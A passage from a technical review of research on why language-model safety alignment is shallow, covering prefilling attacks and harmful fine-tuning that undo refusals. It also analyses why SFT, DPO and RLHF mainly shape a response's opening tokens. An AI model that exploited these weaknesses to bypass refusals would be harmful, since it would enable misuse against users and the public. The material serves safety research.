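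The curve should therefore be considered alongside a test of behaviour. When the response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases. With 40 tokens in place, it did so in 57.0 percent. The model's normal rate is zero, so these results are strong evidence that its safety depends heavily on the opening of the response. But many of the continuations were not harmful, so "shallow" is best read as a matter of degree.

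Qi and colleagues also tested whether protecting the first few tokens during later fine-tuning would preserve refusal, as it should if refusal depends on those tokens. When they fine-tuned the Llama chat model to summarise dialogues, a harmless task, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and weakly discouraged changes to later ones. The rate rose to only 3.2 percent, and the summaries were nearly as good. The Gemma chat model lost almost no safety even without the penalty, so there was little for the penalty to prevent. The Llama result shows that keeping the opening intact is enough to preserve most refusals, although later tokens may also contribute.

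Output probabilities also reveal only a limited amount about the rest of the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that a model's internal states can still separate harmful from harmless text deep into a response. This information can be present even though the curve shows that it has little effect on the next token.

### Later measurements

Llama 2 and Gemma date from 2023 and early 2024, so it matters whether the pattern appears in other models. Bach and colleagues ran the closest repetition, again with HEx-PHI requests, on Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence between the aligned and base models started at about 1.8 and declined to about 0.5. The general shape is the same, although the later value is more than a quarter of the early one. The paper names the aligned model as Llama 3 8B Instruct in one place and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in another. If the aligned and base models came from different generations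 of Llama, some of the divergence would come from that difference.

Bach and colleagues then changed the later predictions directly by lowering the scores of tokens that the base model preferred during generation. This kept the divergence between 6 and 10 throughout the response. The rate of harmful continuations after a four-token compliant opening dropped from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, which supports the claim that closeness to the base model at late positions is part of the problem. The intervention is blunt, though, because it pushes the output away from the base model in every respect and much further than normal training does.

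*SafeCOMM* (2025) reports the same pattern in three models fine-tuned for telecommunications. On harmful requests from that field, the models differed sharply from their base models in the first few tokens, then quickly converged with them. This fine-tuning had weakened the models' safety, so these results may make ordinary safety training look shallower than it is.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that safety training can also affect tokens well beyond the opening of a response. The paper tested standard DPO on 8- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi 1.5 that lacked their earlier safety training. Between token positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, DPO lowered the log-probability of the actual next token by an average of 3.3, which corresponds to a roughly 27-fold drop in probability.

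This measure differs from the KL divergence because it follows only the tokens in the unsafe text. That text also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and DPO explicitly lowers the probability of rejected responses. When a response began harmfully, the three models continued it harmfully in 82 to 89 percent of cases before standard DPO and in 34 to 60 percent after. So DPO did affect later positions, but how much it suppressed particular tokens overstates how reliably the models would recover from a harmful start.

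The curve in *ShallowDefend* shows where the paper's own reinforcement learning changed a chat model. The models the paper calls "base", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, had both already been post-trained. The curve is therefore not another replication of the finding that ordinary safety training is shallow, for which the paper cites Qi and colleagues.

For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the one relevant curve has a different shape. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains such models with rewards for identifying harmful intent in a request, keeping both the reasoning and the answer safe, and making the two consistent. The divergence from the model before this training stays high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data, so the change isn't just a broad shift in style.

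This is evidence that training can change a model's predictions throughout a response. It is weak evidence about standard safety training, because the curve describes a method designed to affect more than the first few tokens. The positions also aren't directly comparable with Qi's, because a reasoning model's output usually begins with its reasoning. A refusal may start hundreds of tokens later and still depend just as much on its own first few words.

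No such curve appears to have been published for a frontier model. Outsiders would have difficulty producing one because they would need detailed next-token probabilities from both the finished model and its base model, and companies with closed models don't normally release the base model. Most of the direct evidence still comes from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

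## Why imitation and preference pairs mostly teach the opening words

Training changes the first few words of a response most, even though neither the supervised loss nor the DPO loss weights them more heavily. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, by Lyu, Jia and colleagues, proposes that this happens because a base model can already continue a refusal once one has begun, which leaves training little to correct after the opening.

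### From confident predictions to small updates

Training lowers a loss by changing the model's parameters in small steps. Each step is based on the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. A token whose loss has a small gradient hardly affects the step, and Lyu and colleagues argue that the later tokens of a refusal have small gradients.

They start from a property they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has it if, for every response in the data and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model gives each actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$:

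$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c$$

In other words, once a response is under way, the model is nearly certain how it continues. Their standard example is computer code, where the syntax leaves few choices. They assume the same of refusals and harmful answers, partly because Qi's base models usually continued refusing when given a refusal opening. Every response ends, so placing $t_c$ after the last token always satisfies the condition, and the assumption matters only if $t_c$ comes early.

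The next step concerns the last operation in the model. For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores make little difference. With only two tokens, the probability of one rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$ as its score increases, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. For a full vocabulary, let $A$ be the matrix of how fast each probability changes with each score. Lyu and colleagues show that

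$$\|A\|_F^2\ \le\ 1-\sum_i p_i^2\ <\ 2\epsilon$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$, and the last inequality holds whenever one token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

The parameters affect the probabilities only through the scores. If the scores change with the parameters at a rate of at most $C$, the gradient of a late token's log-probability is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$, or about $0.14\,C$ when $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The DPO gradient consists of the same kind of log-probability gradients, for the refusal and the harmful text, so the bound applies to both losses.

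The argument so far covers only the first update. If that update barely changes the late predictions, they are still confident afterwards, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$, so the next update barely changes them either. The paper's theorem shows that, for any fixed number of steps, a small enough learning rate leaves the late next-token probabilities within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

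The same reasoning applies to late positions in harmful answers. Supervised tuning on refusals never trains on those positions, but it could still change the model's predictions there, because the model uses the same parameters at every position. If the base model is nearly certain of the next word in a set of burglary instructions, the tuning has little effect on that prediction.

The theorem only limits how far predictions late in the response move, and it assumes that training succeeds on the opening words. The permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of training steps grows, so the theorem in effect limits how far the parameters can move in total.

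### What happens at realistic probabilities

As an invented example, suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the second 0.3, and each of the next ten 0.9. The loss is 3.91 on the first token, 1.20 on the second, and 0.105 on each of the other ten. The total is 6.17, and the first two tokens account for about 83 percent of it.

Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each actual next token. The average rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They say this supports a "soft" version of their assumption, because 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where the same idea can be worded in many ways.

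That is a fair description of prose, but it would make the opening a small part of the loss. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Suppose a refusal has 325 tokens, as in Qi's Llama example. If the first two had the probabilities in the invented example and the other 323 had probability 0.5, the later tokens would add about 224 to the loss and the opening only 5.1, or roughly 2 percent of the total. In practice the later share would be even larger, because an average of 0.5 includes some very improbable tokens with large losses.

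The theorem doesn't help here either. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5, it limits the gradient of a late token to at most $2C$, but the gradient of a log-probability is already at most $\sqrt{2}\,C$, whatever the token's probability.

### The part of the loss that training can remove

A stronger version of the argument depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the data, and not on the size of the loss. When the next token in a training example is $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $p-e_y$, where $p$ is the model's list of probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with 1 for the token $y$ and 0 for every other token. Now suppose that many training refusals reach the same point and continue in different ways, with frequencies $q$. The average gradient is then

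$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,(p-e_y)=p-q$$

For example, suppose half of the written refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model already gives each word a probability of 0.5. Each example has a loss of 0.69 at that word, but the examples with "help" raise its score as much as the examples with "assist" lower it, so on average nothing changes. At the first token, nearly every refusal has "I", which the base model gives a probability of only 0.02, so nearly all the examples raise the score of "I".

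The average loss splits accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}(-\log p_y)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the data are. Training cannot reduce it and can only reduce the divergence. Hundreds of late tokens with little divergence can therefore make up most of the total loss while barely affecting the updates.

This version requires only that the base model continue a refusal in roughly the same variety of ways as the training data do. That condition is much weaker than near certainty, and more plausible. Lyu's measurements don't test it, because an average probability of 0.5 could occur with either a good match or a poor one.

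This explanation would also fail in some cases. If a developer's refusals always end by suggesting a locksmith and the base model's almost never do, the tokens of that suggestion will get a strong and consistent gradient. Gradients also cancel exactly only across many examples with the same context, and two refusals seldom share more than their first few words. A model that goes through a small dataset many times may instead memorise each wording, which can change its predictions of later words a lot.

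Even then, the model would only learn how refusals continue. The training data would still contain no refusals after "Sure, here is how" because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally begin a response by helping and then refuse. This is a safer explanation of why imitation fails to teach recovery because it doesn't depend on small gradients.

One of Lyu's experiments fits this explanation well. The researchers trained the Llama 2 7B chat model for ten more passes on 256 ordinary refusals, mixed with harmless examples. They then started its replies with the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer. In 75.3 percent of cases, none of the usual refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. When the replies started with 100 harmful tokens, the figure was 84.3 percent. Searching for stock phrases is a crude test because it misses refusals in other words, but the results gave no sign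 that the extra training on complete refusals had taught the model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the gradients comes from an experiment that removed safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and recorded the loss and the gradient at each position. Both were much larger over the first few tokens than later. Six updates raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. We would expect these results from the gap between $p$ and $q$ if the chat model's answers and the harmful ones differed mainly in their openings. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but a model learning to refuse may not show the same pattern.

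### DPO needs a margin, from wherever it comes

In DPO, the gradient for a pair of responses is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big),\qquad m=\Delta_c-\Delta_r$$

The DPO loss depends on the margin $m$, and the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ weights each pair. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a margin of 40, it is about 0.018, so the pair has almost stopped contributing. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of DPO for teaching refusals, because the weight can vanish before the refusal has become likely.

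The margin is a sum over all the tokens in both responses, and the loss is the same whichever tokens supply it. In principle, the opening could supply all of it. In the invented example, raising the refusal's first two tokens to near certainty adds 5.1 to the margin. The remaining 34.9 could come from "Sure", "here" and "is" in the harmful text, if training made each of them about 100,000 times less likely. That is extreme, although log-probabilities have no lower limit. A larger $\beta$ makes it far easier for the opening to supply the whole margin. At 0.5, a margin of 8 produces the same weight, and the combined probability of the three words needs to fall by a factor of only about 18.

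The opening also attracts more of the update. The first token is the one position where the refusal and the harmful text always have exactly the same context, namely the user's request. Zhao and colleagues work out the gradient for a response treated as a single token, and their result applies to the first token of a longer response. The model's own probabilities cancel:

$$(e_{\text{I}}-p)-(e_{\text{Sure}}-p)=e_{\text{I}}-e_{\text{Sure}}$$

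Apart from the weight on the pair, each update therefore pushes the score of "I" up and the score of "Sure" down with equal strength, however confident the model already is. Once the two texts diverge, their contexts differ and nothing cancels, so a confident prediction again produces a small gradient. DPO can keep widening the first-token margin long after the model has, in practice, stopped opening with "Sure".

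The preference loss still has a term that lowers the probability of each later token in the harmful text, which supervised tuning on refusals lacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured an average drop of 3.3 in log-probability per token for standard DPO. Over 80 positions, that adds more than 260 to the margin, several times what it takes to shrink the weight to almost nothing at a $\beta$ of 0.1. So although the opening could supply the whole margin, it clearly didn't in that experiment.

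Zhao and colleagues found that DPO changed the model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens. Supervised training on recovery examples spread the change more evenly, though the different training data partly explains this. After a harmful opening, the model trained with DPO also gave the words of a safe response a lower probability than the original model did.

DPO can make harmful text less likely without making a refusal more likely. When an update lowers one token's score, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to the probability they already have, so most of the increase goes to the most likely alternative. Halfway through a list of burglary steps, that alternative is probably another wording of the next step. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, by Ren and Sutherland, calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why running DPO for too long can make even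 the preferred responses less likely.

### Gradient entanglement

The preferred response can also lose probability because it resembles the rejected one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. After one small DPO step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

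$$\delta_c\approx\kappa\big(\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\big),\qquad \delta_r\approx\kappa\big(g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2\big)$$

where $\kappa$ combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the weight on the pair. The product $g_c\cdot g_r$ is large when the parameter changes that would raise one response would also raise the other. Suppose $\|g_c\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_r\|^2$ is 9 and the product is 5. The preferred response then changes by $-\kappa$ and the rejected one by $-4\kappa$. Both become less likely, yet the margin has grown by $3\kappa$, so the loss goes down. With other values, both can become more likely, which is worse when the rejected response is dangerous.

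The gradients of two responses have a larger inner product when the responses share wording. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse a simplified model with two responses that differ only in one token in the middle. Under their assumptions, a DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, makes the preferred token more likely, and makes the shared tokens after it less likely. They also trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct answer became more likely when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both responses continued with the same words, and the drop was larger when that shared ending was longer.

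A refusal and a set of burglary instructions differ from the first word and share little wording after it, so entanglement should be weaker in such a pair. Entanglement is a greater danger when both responses are refusals. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes this problem in pairs generated by models that already had some safety training, where the preferred and rejected responses were both refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. In a simpler case of the same problem, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

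Preference pairs most reliably teach a model to open with a refusal when the rejected response opens by complying. If both responses begin with "I cannot", the opening words provide no contrast for the model to learn from, and training can weaken refusal instead of improving it.

### Is position itself the cause?

Bach and colleagues also attribute shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens, but they trace this concentration to the structure of next-token training. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention computations. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

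Both reasons are doubtful for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes every position with the same number of layers, and its attention heads can connect a late token directly to an early one, so the path from the loss to the parameters is no longer for token 200 than for token 2. The parameters are also shared across positions, so hardly any are specific to early tokens. And if next-token training inherently gave late positions too little gradient, base models should predict later tokens poorly after pretraining, but they predict them well.

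Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it. They find that trained models end up closer to the base model at late positions, and that pushing them away from it there makes them safer. These results show that the late predictions matter for safety, but not why training changed them less. Lyu's account also predicts that the difference from the base model shrinks at later positions.

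Recovery examples help tell the two accounts apart because they put a refusal late in the response but keep the ordinary supervised loss. Training on them moved the late predictions of Qi's model much further from the base model's. That is hard to explain if late tokens get weak gradients simply because they are late, but it makes sense if the gradient depends on how far the model's predictions are from the data, since a model partway through burglary instructions gives "I cannot" a very low probability.

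## Why a reward on the whole response gives little signal after harm is decided

In reinforcement learning, a single score for the finished reply is used to train every token in it. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, from March 2026, Young works out how much of this signal reaches each position. Young's argument depends on whether the next token can still change how harmful the response will be, whereas the argument about supervised tuning and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* depends on how confident the model already is about its next token.

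### Expected harm, token by token

Young assumes a function that gives every finished response a harm score between 0 and 1. It could stand for a reward model, a classifier or a human judge. For a response that has got as far as position $t$, the expected harm is

$$h_t=\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big)$$

where the average runs over all the ways the model itself might finish the response. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the model's average harm on this request. After the last token, $h_T$ is the actual verdict. In between, "Sure" raises the expected harm, "I cannot" lowers it, and a comma usually leaves it about where it was.

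The change at each token is $\Delta_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$. Given the text so far, this change averages zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already averages over every token that could come next. (A sequence with this property is called a martingale.) It follows that the changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the verdict:

$$I_t=\mathbb{E}\big(\Delta_t^2\big),\qquad \sum_{t}I_t=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{Harm}(y)\big)$$

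Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$. It measures how much the token at that position reduces uncertainty about the verdict.

Suppose a toy model writes only two tokens. The first complies with probability 0.7 and otherwise refuses, and a refusal is always harmless. After a compliant start, the second token corrects course with probability 0.1, which makes the response harmless. If it doesn't, the harm score is 1. Expected harm is therefore 0.9 after a compliant start and 0 after a refusal, so the harm information at the first token is $0.9^2\times0.7\times0.3$, or 0.170. The second token affects harm only after a compliant start, and its harm information is $0.7\times0.9\times0.1$, or 0.063. The table compares this model with one trained to comply at the first token only 1 percent of the time, with the second token's probabilities unchanged.

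| Quantity | Before training | After training the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a compliant start | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Chance of correction after a compliant start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average harm | 0.63 | 0.009 |
| Harm information, first token | 0.170 | 0.0080 |
| Harm information, second token | 0.063 | 0.0009 |
| Variance in harm at the second token, given a compliant start | 0.09 | 0.09 |

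### The gradient at one position

To reduce harm, training needs to know how the average harm changes with the model's parameters. A standard identity from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, gives the answer as an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Harm}\big)=\mathbb{E}\Big(\mathrm{Harm}(y)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Young then writes the harm score as $h_0$ plus all the changes $\Delta_s$ and looks at the term for one position $t$. Most of it vanishes. The gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero over the tokens that could appear there, because their probabilities must always add up to one. So $h_0$ and the changes before $t$, which don't depend on the token at $t$, contribute nothing. The changes after $t$ average to zero whichever token the model picks at $t$, so they drop out as well. Only $\Delta_t$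 is left, and the contribution of position $t$ is

$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big(\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

where the covariance is over the choice of the token at $t$. A position gets a signal only if the tokens that could appear there lead to different amounts of expected harm.

Suppose the toy model has one parameter that raises the log-odds of complying at the first token and another that raises the log-odds of correcting at the second. Before training, the gradients of average harm with respect to these parameters are 0.189 and −0.063. Once training has reduced compliant starts to 1 percent, they are 0.0089 and −0.0009. The signal is then about 21 times weaker at the first token and 70 times weaker at the second.

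The harm horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. Young proves that the first $k$ tokens determine the score exactly when every later position has zero harm information. At those later positions, $h_t$ is the same whichever token comes next, so its covariance with anything is zero and $G_t=0$. For example, if a grader flags any reply with working burglary instructions, then once a reply has given them, the average gradient will not push the model toward ending with a warning about prison rather than "Good luck!", or the reverse.

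An exact horizon is an idealisation. A softmax output gives every token some probability, so even after "I cannot" there is a minute chance that the reply will go on to give the instructions. For the horizon to fall at position $k$, the grader would have to ignore everything after it. Young covers the more realistic case with a bound,

$$\|G_t\|^2\le I_t\,\bar F$$

where $\bar F$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect a token's log-probability. Low harm information therefore means a weak gradient. The gradient can be much weaker than this, though. In the toy model, the bound for the second token falls by a factor of about 8 while the actual gradient falls by a factor of 70.

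### Decided, or just rare

Harm information can be close to zero for two different reasons, which become visible if we write it as a sum over the texts that could come before position $t$:

$$I_t=\sum_{y_{<t}}\pi_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)\ \mathrm{Var}\big(h_t\mid y_{<t}\big)$$

The variance is zero when the harm is already decided, and the probability that multiplies it is close to zero when the model hardly ever writes that text. In the toy model, the variance after a compliant start is 0.09 both before and after training, so the second token can still change the verdict as much as before. The product drops from 0.063 to 0.0009 only because compliant starts become rare, occurring in one response in a hundred after training.

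Qi and colleagues had already argued informally that a model that refuses from the first word almost never writes a harmful opening, so RLHF almost never penalises what the model would write after one. This explanation doesn't assume that the opening determines whether the response is harmful.

There is also a formal result about whole prompts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is small whenever the reward varies little across the model's own responses to it:

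$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the average reward on the prompt, $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's output scores, and $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. PPO's gradient vanishes in the same way. If the reward is the absence of harm, its variance is the sum of Young's harm information over all positions, so the two results are consistent. In the toy model, training the first token cuts the standard deviation from 0.48 to 0.09.

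Razin and colleagues studied models that get stuck with a low reward. They tested GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation datasets, and in three of them found many inputs whose reward was low and hardly varied. Reinforcement learning had little effect on those inputs. A model that refuses nearly everything harmful is instead stuck with an almost perfect reward. Developers can't tell from its average reward that it has never learned to correct itself after starting a response with "Sure".

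Collecting more samples can help developers if compliant starts are merely rare, but not if the harm is already decided, because then the grader gives the same score however the reply continues. If compliant starts are rare, the same grader would give a strong signal on any reply that began with one. In the toy model, 100,000 responses would include about 1,000 compliant starts and 100 corrections, which is enough to learn from. If compliant starts happened once in a million, the same sample would probably include none. Razin and colleagues point out that the supervised loss can still provide a signal in such cases, since its examples don't have to come from the model. On some of their datasets, brief supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

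The training objective also gives little weight to what the model does after it starts to comply with a harmful request, because the model rarely starts that way by itself. Developers still care about this behavior, because someone who can write the first words of the reply can make it start that way every time.

### Where the optimum lies

Young goes on to ask where training ends up. The objective is $\lambda$ times the average harm plus the KL divergence from the base model, so $\lambda$ plays the part of $1/\beta$ in the usual formula. At the minimum, for small $\lambda$, the average divergence at position $t$ satisfies

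$$D^{(t)}_{\mathrm{KL}}=O(\lambda^2 I_t)$$

The tuned model should therefore stay close to the base model at positions with little harm information. Young describes this as divergence "tracking" harm information and offers it as an explanation for the curve that Qi and colleagues measured.

The result matches Qi and colleagues' findings less closely than it appears to. It sets only an upper limit on divergence, so divergence can be small even where harm information is high. It also describes weak safety training, in which the model stays close to the base model throughout. Finally, $D^{(t)}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is an average over responses that the trained model writes, most of which are refusals. Qi and colleagues instead fed their models harmful answers that another model had written. A model could have a low average divergence at late positions and still differ sharply from the base model on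 a harmful answer.

An exact formula avoids the small $\lambda$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as a separate action and show that, at the optimum,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r_t+V^*_{t+1}-V^*_t$$

where $r_t$ is any reward paid at that token and $V^*_t$ is the value of the position just before it, roughly the reward still to come, less the KL cost of getting it. With a single reward at the end, $r_t$ is zero until the last token. If no later token can affect the reward, the value stays constant, and the optimal model gives each token the same probability as the reference model. This agrees with Young about positions past the horizon.

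The formula contains no term for how often the model reaches a position, however, so the optimal model can change substantially even after rare starts. Suppose the reference is the toy model before training and $\lambda$ is 4.4, which corresponds to the factor of 81 used in earlier examples. The optimal model complies at the first token about 21 percent of the time. After a compliant start, it corrects itself about 90 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. If we supplied the compliant start ourselves, as Qi and colleagues did, the divergence at the second token would be 1.76, more than three times the 0.52 at the first. The optimum of a standard objective is therefore deep in this example. The objective's minimum is 0.97, while a model that changes only its first token can get no lower than 1.16.

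The result depends heavily on how often the reference model corrects itself. If it corrects itself after one compliant start in a thousand instead of one in ten, the optimal model does so only about 7.5 percent of the time, and a model that changes only the first token comes within about 0.002 of the best possible value. Shallow alignment is then nearly optimal, and further optimisation would gain almost nothing.

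Young penalizes divergence from the base model, whereas developers usually penalize divergence from the model after supervised tuning. The theory therefore predicts that reinforcement learning leaves the model's predictions for late tokens close to those of the supervised-tuned model. They would also match the base model's predictions only if supervised tuning had been shallow too.

### Does the argument cover DPO?

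Young lists DPO among the methods the analysis covers, but the zero-gradient theorem applies to averages over responses that the current model writes, while DPO trains on fixed pairs of responses. If a rejected response gives the full burglary instructions and then adds "Good luck!", the update also pushes down the probability of "Good luck!", even though those words came after the harm was decided.

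The result about the optimum carries over to DPO more easily. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution if the data are unlimited, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the language model can represent the ideal policy. Then DPO's optimum also keeps the reference model's probabilities for tokens past the horizon. But the two methods approach the optimum differently, and they can reach different solutions when those conditions fail. For example, DPO can do strictly worse if the language model can't represent the ideal policy. Real safety data consist of a limited number of pairs, and training stops well before any optimum, so we can conclude little from Young's theorems about what DPO does to late tokens in practice.

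### Shared weights

The small-$\lambda$ result assumes that each position has its own parameters. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes "I cannot" more likely at the first token can also make it more likely at the fiftieth. This effect could be large. Suppose the toy model had a single parameter that raised the log-odds of refusing or correcting equally at both positions. Cutting compliant starts from 70 percent to 1 percent would then raise the chance of correction from 10 percent to 96 percent, with no signal from the second token. With fully separate parameters, the chance would stay at 10 percent. Real models presumably fall in between.

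In an appendix, Young derives a version for shared parameters and concedes that late positions can move away from the base model. Young calls these changes incidental and proves that they are uncorrelated with harm past the horizon. But the harm score no longer varies there, so any change would be uncorrelated with it, even a large increase in refusals. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the model gains no ability to turn back from a harmful response.

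Young nevertheless predicts that aligned models will differ from their base models late in harmful answers without being any more likely to produce the words that start a refusal. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this. Bach and colleagues measured a late divergence that is compatible with the prediction, but they didn't report whether refusal words had become more likely at those positions, which would decide the question.

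### What the grader scores

Young's harm function measures only harm. Graders like those of Mu and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues also score the quality of a refusal, so the words after "I cannot" still get a training signal.

The reward signal that remains after harm is decided mostly trains the model to write better refusals. Suppose a harmful reply scores 0, a bare refusal 0.6 and a refusal with reasons 1, and that a refusing model gives reasons half the time. The variance in reward after a refusal is then 0.04. If the model refuses 99 percent of the time, refusals contribute 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396 to the reward version of harm information at later tokens, about 44 times the 0.0009 that comes from correcting compliant starts.

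The grader also determines where the horizon falls. If any disallowed content earns the lowest mark, as it did from Mu's annotators, a reply that explains how to pick the lock and then stops gets the same mark as one that goes on to cover the alarm and the safe. The model therefore gets no signal to stop after the lock-picking, even though most people would prefer that it did. The horizon would come later if the grader scored the amount of harm. It would also come later if the grader judged the content and ignored the opening, because a reply that starts with "Sure" and then recommends a locksmith would score well.

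### One score for many tokens

The covariance formula describes an average over infinitely many samples, but an algorithm such as PPO estimates it from a limited number of responses. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the only reward comes at the end of the response. Each token's advantage is then roughly the final score minus the model's estimate of that score. If the estimate is poor, nearly all the tokens in a response get advantages with the same sign, and the updates are noisy.

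Tokens past the horizon are therefore updated all the time, but in no consistent direction. If a refusal scores well and happens to contain the word "crime", the update reinforces "crime". Another refusal with "offence" will reinforce that word instead, and over enough samples the two updates cancel. In a finite run they don't cancel exactly, so late tokens drift, which is one more reason to expect some divergence at late positions without any gain in safety.

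Noise also makes the rare signal harder to use. In a GRPO group of eight replies, seven might refuse and one might start with "Sure" but then correct itself. If the grader scores only harm, all eight get the same score and the model learns nothing from the correction. If 1 percent of replies start by complying, whether or not they later correct themselves, about 8 percent of groups of eight will include at least one.

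As a remedy, *S2T-RLHF* divides the final score among the sentences of a response and then among the tokens of each sentence. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, this made training much steadier than it was with ordinary PPO. But the score is still for a response the model wrote, so dividing it can't provide information about responses the model never writes. The experiments also didn't measure refusal by position.

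### Can standard objectives produce deep alignment?

Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". This is correct past a strict horizon, but it matters less than it sounds. If no later token can make the response less harmful, then switching to a refusal brings no benefit by that grader's standard.

People who want deep alignment are usually concerned with a point before harm is decided, such as when a reply has begun "Sure, here is how" but doesn't yet explain how to get through a neighbour's door. When Qi and colleagues supplied 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 57 percent of cases. If each request had a 57 percent chance of ending in harm, the outcome would be almost as uncertain as possible. The same average could also come from a model that always continues on some requests and never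 does on others, in which case the harm would be decided for each request. Neither interpretation suggests that the opening words alone determine the outcome for every request.

There is also some direct evidence against the broad claim, showing that a standard objective can change what a model does after a bad start. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ordinary DPO made harmful continuations after a harmful start much less common. Recovery was still far from reliable, and DPO isn't on-policy, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

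For RLHF, the rarity argument explains shallowness better because it does not depend on the harm already being decided. It also supports a weaker conclusion than Young's. The reward does favour recovery wherever recovery would still help, but learning to recover would add very little to the reward of a model that already refuses at the first word, and such a model has very few examples to learn from.

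## How raters, reward models and safety classifiers favour the form of a refusal

Young's analysis assumes a function that scores harm correctly. In practice the score comes from crowdworkers, a reward model fitted to their choices, or a safety classifier, and how a refusal sounds may affect the score from any of them. If a stock apology scores the same as a careful refusal, training does not favour the careful one.

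### Anthropic's evasive assistants

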